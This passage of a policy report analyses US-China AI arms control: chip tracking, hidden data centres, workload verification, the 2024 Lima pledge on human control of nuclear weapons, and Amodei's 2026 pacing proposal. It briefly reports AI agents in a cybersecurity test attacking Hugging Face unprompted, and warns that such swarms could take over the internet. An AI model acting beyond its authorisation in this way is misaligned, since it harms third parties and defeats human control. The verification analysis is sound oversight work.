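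China has since dug some 300 missile silos in its northern and western deserts, and American researchers found them on commercial satellite images in 2021. Satellites cannot easily show which silos hold missiles, but this part of the Chinese force now resembles what the superpowers counted in 1972. Zhao advised Washington to start with limits that satellites can check, and not to press for inspections until the Chinese had seen how they worked. Wu suggested that China observe American-Russian inspections, which is no longer possible. But the United States could still invite Chinese officials to the mock inspections it used to train its own inspectors, as Zhao proposed.

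### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI and divide verification into tracking new chips, watching known data centres and finding hidden ones. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI. They think tracking new chips is manageable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Under an agreement, each chip could be tracked from the factory to a registered data centre.

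Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of them. It searched only for large sites, so a determined government could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

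Satellites can find a big data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A 1,000-chip site has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a twelve-metre container. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold for detection rests on this single analysis, and that a government trying to hide a site might conceal up to 100,000 chips.

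Whether this matters depends on the limit. The proposals they compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a secret run would take roughly this long:

| Size of the training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
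| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The strictest limits are therefore the easiest to break in secret. A cap of 10²⁷ would be much harder to break at a hidden site today, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Governments would have to lower the cap over time, and each cut would make checking harder. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a government could split one training run among several small data centres.

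### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector in a registered data centre must confirm that the operator is doing the work it declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines six layers of checks. Some use the chips themselves, some use equipment attached from outside, and some depend on people, including whistleblowers. The Soviet case shows why checks that depend on people are useful, because a defector exposed what satellites had missed.

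One outside check would record the traffic in and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would turn this traffic into short codes, which wouldn't reveal the data but would no longer match it if anyone altered it. If an inspector later had doubts, the operator would have to produce data that matched the codes, and someone could rerun part of the declared work. The design is still schematic.

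Electricity use is another clue, because chips draw power differently for different tasks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI, with some training hidden inside a declared period of ordinary use. Such measurements are a useful start, but a data centre may hold a hundred thousand chips, and its operator may try to fool the meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place.

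The chip could also produce evidence about its own use. Some processors have a sealed area where programs run out of the owner's reach, and a program there could certify facts about a training run without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such areas need more research before governments could rely on them for this purpose. Both governments would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that there were any, but Beijing is unlikely to trust evidence from an American chip.

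Researchers have found large data centres from space, traced most chips to their owners and taken measurements on single chips, but nobody appears to have tested a complete inspection system in a large data centre against an operator who was trying to cheat.

The Cold War offers a model for such a trial. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate doubted that anyone could check this and refused to approve it. In August and September 1988, each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the blast with their own instruments. The two countries then agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

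### What an inspector would learn

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how a leading company trains its models, or find a security weakness that would help someone steal a model. A good training method may be short enough for a visitor to write down, so the United States has more to lose from openness in AI than it had in nuclear weapons. This reverses part of the Chinese argument, since in AI the stronger side has valuable secrets that the weaker side could copy.

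China would also have much to hide. An American inspector could count the restricted chips that Chinese companies had obtained despite the export controls, and Washington could use the count to close the remaining gaps in those controls. The inspector would also see how well Chinese chips perform and learn the layout of sites that the United States might one day want to sabotage. Chinese officials who had read the American proposals for deterrence by sabotage would almost certainly consider that risk.

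Safety data raises the same problem even without a visit. A full record of safety tests shows what a model can do and how to get past its safeguards. In an American example that Dodge and Hochberg mention, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Any government that received a list of such flaws before they were fixed could use it as a weapon. Chinese regulators also test models for forbidden political content, so detailed Chinese results could show foreigners how to get around the censors. The fear of spying that Zhao found among nuclear experts applies easily to such data, and Chinese law already requires a security review before "important data" leaves the country.

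The inspections at the Votkinsk factory gate suggest a partial answer. The Americans there needed to know only whether a missile was of the banned type, and the sensor was designed to reveal little else. An AI inspector might likewise need to know only whether a training run exceeded the cap. Designers of verification systems are trying to make that check possible while keeping everything else hidden, but checking safety would require revealing more than checking the size of a training run.

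### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think that the whole effort is hopeless. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would hold American companies to every rule. They see nothing that inspectors could usefully count, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon. (By their own account, the AI model Claude drafted most of the part of the article where this argument appears.)

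There is good evidence that Chinese buyers evade American export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese tenders found at least eleven organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But China never agreed to those controls, which Washington imposed. Evasion of them is therefore weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat an agreement that it had signed and that also restrained the United States. Still, if the Chinese government decided to cheat on such an agreement, it could use the same smugglers.

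Their history is one-sided too. They write that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping its agreements, which is true of the biological convention but not of the ceilings on missile launchers, which Moscow largely observed. They also cite the Treaty of Versailles, whose limits Germany broke without punishment. Coe and Vaynman use the same case to show that inspection worked, because British and French officials were satisfied with Allied supervision of Germany and the British began to worry as that supervision wound down in the 1920s. Both accounts can be right, because the Allies could detect violations but would not act on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the hawkish think tank where Dodge works, similarly complains that Washington avoids confronting violators in order to protect the negotiations, a problem that better sensors would not solve.

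Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also requires much of what they call impossible. They want strict controls on advanced chips, including those already in circulation, and on cloud access to them. A government able to enforce such controls would know where most of the chips were, which is the first thing an agreement would need. They could reply that export controls slow China even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty slows only the side that obeys it if the other cheats. This is a serious objection to a ban or a very low cap, under which a small hidden data centre could make a large difference. It is a weaker objection to a high cap, because a government with 10,000 secret chips would gain little on a rival that openly ran hundreds of thousands.

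## Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons: the 2024 US-China statement

The United States and China have published one understanding about AI and nuclear weapons. It sets no numerical limits, so it needs no inspectors. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached it in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry used the same words in English the next day, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), and listed them among the meeting's "common understandings".

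McGuire describes an agreement that a human, not an AI, would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments presumably meant that, but they did not issue a joint document, and the sentence they shared is looser than McGuire's description. It affirms a need rather than making a promise, and it never mentions AI, although it comes between a sentence on AI safety and another on developing military AI prudently.

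### The road to Lima

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted similar wording that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

In Lima, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, took questions about the agreement. The White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), is more informative about American motives than Chinese ones. Sullivan said that nobody was about to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. He saw a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on almost anything in either field. When a reporter asked whether China's position had changed, he said that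 the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside a year earlier, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

He also distinguished the pledge from arms control, which he said concerned how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He classed the pledge as "nuclear risk reduction", meaning ways to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. That label may have made the pledge easier for China to accept, because China had suspended its official arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

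China had declined to endorse a broader text two months before Lima. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul at the second conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The blueprint used the American wording, which covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons.

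The word "informing" would cover the analysis of satellite warnings and the advice officers give a leader, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China may have had other reasons to refuse in Seoul, such as reluctance to adopt a text drafted by American allies. But it did accept the version that didn't cover its warning systems. Hiim and Trøan had expected Beijing to find wider forums harder to refuse, but in this case it refused the multilateral text and accepted the bilateral one.

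The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the nuclear sentence was the notable new element in the White House account and that the rest largely repeated the account from Woodside.

### Early warning, advice and the missing definition

Neither government has defined human control. Suppose an AI system reports an attack, a second one recommends a response, and a president approves it after two minutes because there is no time to question either system. The Lima statement allows this because a human made the decision.

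The Soviet Union came close to acting on a false warning in September 1983. Its satellites reported the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He judged that it was false, partly because he did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. Petrov did not control any weapons, but his report would have influenced whoever decided whether to launch them.

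Some invented numbers illustrate how AI could make such a report less reliable. Suppose that on any given check there is a one-in-a-million chance that an attack is under way. A sensor detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. If it sounds an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

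The second alarm adds that much evidence only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. If one AI model interprets the data from both, a single error in the model can produce both alarms. In the worst case, the second alarm adds no evidence and the chance of a real attack is still 1 per cent, though an officer who sees both alarms might believe it is 99 per cent.

Both countries have reasons to use AI in the areas that the Lima sentence omits. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded the American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. American defence officials believe that China, which used to plan on absorbing a strike before responding, is moving towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That could leave its leader ten minutes to decide instead of hours,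 which would make a fast computer much more useful.

The statement also provides no way to verify compliance. An inspector would have to see how an order travels from a leader to a missile crew and what software handles it on the way, which are among the most closely guarded military secrets. When asked whether Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied that the incoming administration had given no assurances about anything.

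### What Trump and Xi have added

Trump and Xi talked about human control of AI twice in the autumn of 2026, but neither government appears to have published a new version of the nuclear pledge. When they met at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the translation in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he said that "the two sides" should maintain human control. Both versions attribute this view to Xi alone. The eight outcomes that Xinhua listed two days later do not include it, and the American passage on AI covers only the new dialogue and the incident channel.

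Lonergan thinks Xi's remark echoes the 2024 statement from Lima. But the remark is broader, since AI under human control could refer to a chatbot, a drone or a system that escapes its developers, while that statement was specifically about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November followed the same pattern. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", but it reports no agreement on military decisions.

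The account of that agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. As quoted by AsiaOne, he gave at least two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the first rule, a human would have to be involved when a drone chooses its next target. Under the second, a general could order an attack and let the drones choose all the targets.

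Neither government appears to have published the agreement in writing. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent was close to the talks and had no obvious reason to invent the agreement. Still, a Chinese officer looking for what his government had accepted would find only Xi's general remark.

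| Date | Published by both governments | Published by China only | Said by an American official |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Xi: AI must stay under human control | |
| November 2026 | | Xi: AI must always remain under human control | Bessent: a human must take part before any major military operation |

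### A pledge that cost neither side anything

The Lima statement avoids the obstacles that have stopped other agreements. It does not cap either side's weapons, models or chips, so it cannot lock in an American lead. It requires no inspections, so China does not have to reveal how its small nuclear force would survive an attack. It also restricts both countries equally, since neither seems to have planned to let a computer start a nuclear war.

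Leaders also have a personal reason to like such a rule, since letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would mean giving up their greatest power. Xi has spent years insisting on the Communist Party's absolute command of the army, and he seems very unlikely to delegate that command to software.

Earlier pledges of this kind support the explanation. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their countries' nuclear missiles at each other. Nobody could check this, and crews could probably have restored the old targets within minutes. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and made nuclear threats to keep other countries out of the war.

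In July 2024 China proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four nuclear powers. Like the US-China statement, the treaty would leave arsenals as they are, and nobody could inspect a government's intentions. The United States has always refused to make such a pledge, because it promises Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them even against a conventional attack. China has no such allies to reassure, so it would give up much less. Of the three features, equal sacrifice by both sides therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least to Washington.

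The statement's equal burden on both countries doesn't explain its timing. The same sentence would have required no more of either country at Woodside in 2023, when the two presidents failed to agree on it. China may have wanted the statement in place before Trump returned, or its officials may have needed a year to clear the wording with the army.

McGuire draws the narrower lesson that nuclear use is "likely a class of one", because Washington and Beijing would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. But the two countries gave up very little of that advantage in Lima. They ruled out AI only for the final decision to use nuclear weapons, where it had little to offer them, and they can still use it to detect missiles, choose targets, maintain warheads and draft attack plans.

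McGuire is probably wrong that the class has only one member. If Bessent's account of the second rule is accurate, that rule belongs to it too, since it also covers conventional operations. McGuire was writing before the May 2026 summit and could not have known of it. But the second rule, like the first, requires governments to give up little, because they don't want computers starting conventional wars either. By contrast, the value of autonomous drones depends on their ability to keep fighting when jamming cuts the link to their operators, and neither government has offered to give that up. McGuire is still right that the Lima pledge is a poor template for limits that would require China to give up something it values.

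### Russia and the Perimeter system

Russia does not appear to have answered Dean's invitation. Under its nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This implies that a human makes the decision, but the rule assigns authority within the Russian government and is not a commitment to other countries about AI.

In international talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats accept that human control matters, but they say that each state should choose its own methods and that direct control by an operator need not be the only method. This position is compatible with Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the early 1980s, when it feared that American missiles might kill its leaders before they could order a response. Perimeter entered service in 1985.

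The American journalist David Hoffman describes the Soviet Perimeter system in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership could give advance permission to fire and switch the system on. A few officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the leadership and whether seismic, light and radiation sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the officers were to launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it.

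Perimeter could make a leader less likely to fire on a false alarm. Without it, a leader who hesitated might die before giving an order, leaving the country unable to retaliate. Switching the system on would let him wait to see whether anything exploded. Thomas Schelling made a similar argument for safe retaliatory forces. But an accidental explosion might coincide with a communications failure while the system was on, leaving the officers to interpret the explosion alone. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter the Americans from trying to kill the leadership.

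It is hard to say whether Perimeter satisfies the Lima sentence. The leader gives permission without knowing whether an attack will come, and the officers who launch the rockets know almost nothing beyond their sensor readings. Humans take part at both points, but neither the leader nor the officers make the whole decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that the system was still on duty. Little is publicly known about how much of it is automatic today.

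Two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar in War on the Rocks in 2019. They argued that faster missiles left a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response system using AI. The idea met a hostile reception. Congress took the opposite position in December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, in a defence law requiring that AI not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

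Russian military writers are interested in AI for more ordinary work. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a study from the European Leadership Network in London, quotes Vasily Burenok, who headed a defence ministry research institute, as calling AI one of the main avenues of scientific and technological progress. Other writers it cites describe a diagnostic model for the missile forces' equipment and automated systems that help commanders handle large amounts of contradictory data. One passage describes a process in which radars and command posts detect a launch, but personnel make the final decision on whether it is valid after analysing the missile's flight.

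That passage suggests that Russian officers see a person's judgement as a necessary check on warning systems, as Petrov's was. But it only describes how a system worked, and the authors also want faster decisions, which would leave people less time to check anything.

Moscow would therefore give up almost nothing by agreeing to a sentence like the one from Lima. Its reasons for staying out are more likely to be political. Since 2022 Putin has tied nuclear agreements with Washington to the war in Ukraine, and because Russia uses nuclear threats in that war, it may see little benefit in reassuring anyone. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, brought up the "Dead Hand" in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Trump, who announced the next day that he was moving two submarines.

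### Votes at the UN and signatures at REAIM

The three governments have rarely taken the same position on military AI more broadly. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. A year later the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. China and the United States supported it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

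Russia gives much the same explanation each time. It wants discussion of autonomous weapons to stay with a group of experts in Geneva that works by consensus, and says that General Assembly resolutions in New York split the work. The consensus rule gives Russia a veto in Geneva that it lacks in the General Assembly. Russian diplomats also object to rules drawn up by small groups of like-minded states. This objection has some basis, since the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first REAIM conference in 2023.

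In late 2025, Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons proposed the resolution closest to the Lima pledge. It addressed the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming human control over such systems. About 115 states voted for it. The United States and Russia voted against it, but China did not.

The United States already had such a policy, but the resolution it voted against covered the whole command system, as the Seoul blueprint had, and came from countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. The Trump administration had also turned against UN work on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Later that autumn, the United States also voted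 with Russia against the resolution on autonomous weapons.

American policy changed in the same way at the REAIM conferences. The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action at The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the Seoul blueprint, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but fear restricting themselves while their rivals remain free.

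Any one of these votes is limited evidence of a government's position on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States supported such control in Seoul and Lima but opposed a resolution on it in New York, although its own policy had not changed. China refused one text on the subject and agreed to another within ten weeks. The forum, the sponsors and the exact scope of the wording seem to have mattered at least as much as the principle.

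### Jiang's next steps

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University takes the Lima pledge as a starting point. In his paper on Chinese perspectives, Jiang makes eight recommendations, five of which would ask the two governments to do something specific about AI, unmanned systems or nuclear safety:

| Proposal | Would it limit what a military can do? | What would each side have to reveal? | Who would give up more? |
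|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons | No | Nothing | Neither |
| Don't attack AI systems in nuclear command | Yes | Possibly which networks are nuclear | Probably the United States |
| Keep nuclear weapons off unmanned platforms | Yes | Possibly what a platform carries | Neither at present, but Russia if it joined |
| Set up crisis procedures for unmanned equipment and space assets | No | Some facts after an incident | Neither, on paper |
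| Maintain fail-safe mechanisms | No | Nothing, if each side works alone | Neither |

Reaffirming the pledge is the easiest step. Trump and Xi could have repeated the sentence from Lima at any of their three meetings so far in 2026, and a fourth is due in Miami in mid-December. Trump may not want to repeat Biden's wording, but he could make the same pledge in his own words.

A promise not to attack AI systems in nuclear command is more valuable but much harder to make. Jiang worries that nuclear, space and computer networks now overlap, so a cyberattack on a satellite ground station might accidentally damage nuclear communications. This overlap makes a promise desirable but also difficult to write. Some Chinese missile units can fire either nuclear or conventional warheads, and American warning satellites are used in both nuclear and conventional war. If each side declared every network nuclear,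 it would also protect much of its conventional force, but naming only the truly nuclear networks would give the other side a list of targets.

The United States would probably give up more than China under a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command networks, because its cyber forces are strong and China's smaller arsenal depends more on every message getting through. Protecting the whole network would be simpler than protecting only its AI systems, since an attacker may not know which parts use AI. The Cold War superpowers' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites is only a partial precedent, because both sides needed those satellites to check the same treaty.

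The ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms needs a careful definition, because every ballistic missile is unmanned. Jiang presumably has in mind drones and underwater vehicles that can travel for a long time before they attack. Neither the United States nor China is known to have a nuclear-armed one, so for now both could accept the ban without giving up any known weapon. The only known project is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead. Russia would have to scrap it to join the ban, but a treaty between the United States and China alone would not affect it.

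Fail-safe mechanisms keep a weapon from working without authorisation. Each country can improve its own without telling anyone, but sharing the technology is harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share electronic locks for nuclear weapons with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The same fear might limit cooperation on AI safeguards for nuclear command.

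Jiang also wants more research on how armed forces use AI, so that the two countries can define what "meaningful human control" looks like in practice. A useful definition would not have to reveal how either country's command system works. For example, the two governments could declare that they will never treat two warnings as independent if the same AI model produced both. This rule would not affect their arsenals and would burden both countries about equally, and each would have good reason to follow it even if the other did not.

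## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and Beijing's reply

The Lima statement required neither government to give up anything it wanted. In September 2026 the head of an American AI company proposed something much more demanding, a deliberate slowdown in frontier AI development. Within two days Donald Trump had played down the idea and China's foreign ministry had responded by complaining about "fearmongering".

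### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why he thought the AI industry was moving too fast. First, AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

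He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, without a halt to training.

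His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators, such as the American organisation METR, the same sort of access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it would be to check compliance.

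The passages on China caused most of the trouble. Amodei wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He wanted Washington to protect the lead by blocking sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and by acting against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation.

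Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He argued that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if nothing went wrong, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei never explains what leading in AI means. One country might have the best model while the other used AI in more factories, and a small lead in models does not by itself produce drones. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as something that may escape human control, except when China has it. This second criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the risk of Chinese projects losing control before he mentions drones.

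### How much time the American lead can buy

Suppose the American companies are eight months ahead, which is McGuire's estimate, and then work at half speed. The time they gain depends on what China does:

| What China does | Months until it draws level | Extra time the Americans have gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 16 | 8 months |
| Slows to three-quarters speed because of chip controls | 32 | 16 months |
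| Agrees to work at half speed too | Never | No limit |

In the first row, the Americans make eight months' progress in sixteen months while the Chinese make sixteen months' progress, which closes the eight-month gap. However gradually the Americans slow down, they gain only as much time as their original lead. Eight months is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and if the Asia Society is right that the lead is two to three months, the Americans would gain only that much. Chinese companies learn from American models, so an American slowdown might also slow them a little and increase the time gained.

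The export controls are therefore an important part of the plan, because slowing China by a quarter doubles the time available for safety research. A Chinese official could accept Amodei's argument about the danger and still notice that much of the extra time would come from slowing his own country.

A slowdown by both countries would gain the most time, but it would also preserve the American advantage. China would need sixteen months instead of eight to reach today's American level, and it would still be just as far behind. Chinese strategists have suspected this kind of freeze since the test ban, though here the limit would be on speed instead of numbers. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept the Chinese objection. They think that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use a threat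 they call "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

The first row is hard to reconcile with the view that the plan is only about containment, because in it the United States uses up its whole lead on safety and China catches up. But Amodei also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. Both can be true only if China slows down too, willingly or not.

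### The first days

Some of Amodei's competitors quickly supported the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to let in independent evaluators on the same terms, in a message reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, whose companies also build frontier models, endorsed the essay. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Leicht and Singer point out that the industry had not yet agreed on what to measure. It could measure a model's abilities, the computing power a company uses, or how much of that power goes to building new systems instead of running existing ones.

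On Sunday 13 September, a day before the Chinese foreign ministry spoke, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). His attitude mattered for both the American and international halves of the plan. Leicht notes that the companies would need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and to stop anyone from defecting, and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Even if Xi Jinping had welcomed the essay, the American government would not have been willing to make the deal.

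On the same Sunday, the state newspaper Global Times published an editorial arguing that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

The foreign ministry's response was milder. Asked about the essay on Monday, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. The essay proposed both slowing AI and restricting China, and it is unclear from the remarks quoted by news agencies which proposal he was rejecting. Leicht and Singer interpret the remarks as a rejection of slowing down, but think the reaction probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent view, and could change if Chinese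 companies begin to see catastrophic risks in their own models.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises the comments of three researchers quoted in a longer Global Times article that day. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei admitted that pacing would need China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. According to Stan, the same newspaper also carried a remark from China's commerce ministry that the essay was further proof of American "technological hegemony". If the ministry did say this, it was treating a businessman's essay as American policy a day after the American president had dismissed the essay's main idea.

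On 17 September, the Russian state outlet Sputnik passed on the Global Times criticism in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). This is weak evidence of what Russian strategists think about a slowdown, which might well benefit Russia because it is far behind.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Also on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator, on the dangers of AI. His ministry runs the country's intelligence services and secret police. The essay was almost certainly not a reply to Amodei's, which came out the day before, because a minister's article in an official journal takes more than a day to prepare.

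Chen lists six major risks, and the first is political. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen writes that hostile forces can use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities, threatening China's political system and ideology. He also describes a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks, and names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it. He doesn't allege that anyone has used either model against China.

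Chen therefore takes one of Amodei's products seriously as a danger. Yet in Cowhig's English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants China to mobilise the whole nation's resources behind it, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. His remedy is to build a system of risk control faster, whereas Amodei would slow the technology to let the rules catch up. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) carries a subheading about technology outpacing the law, and Leicht says something similar about the United States.

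Chen also suspects that safety can be used as a pretext. Countries that lead in AI may cite national security to impose technology controls, "monopolise" industry standards and keep their models closed, according to a Ukrainian summary by Sizov (2026), *Head of Chinese intelligence warns of AI risks*. Xi had complained in July about governments stretching national security too far. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports both Chen's warnings and Beijing's refusal to slow AI development. The two are more compatible than they may seem, because if American models threaten Chinese networks, a security minister has a strong reason to want equally good Chinese ones.

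### The reasons for the refusal

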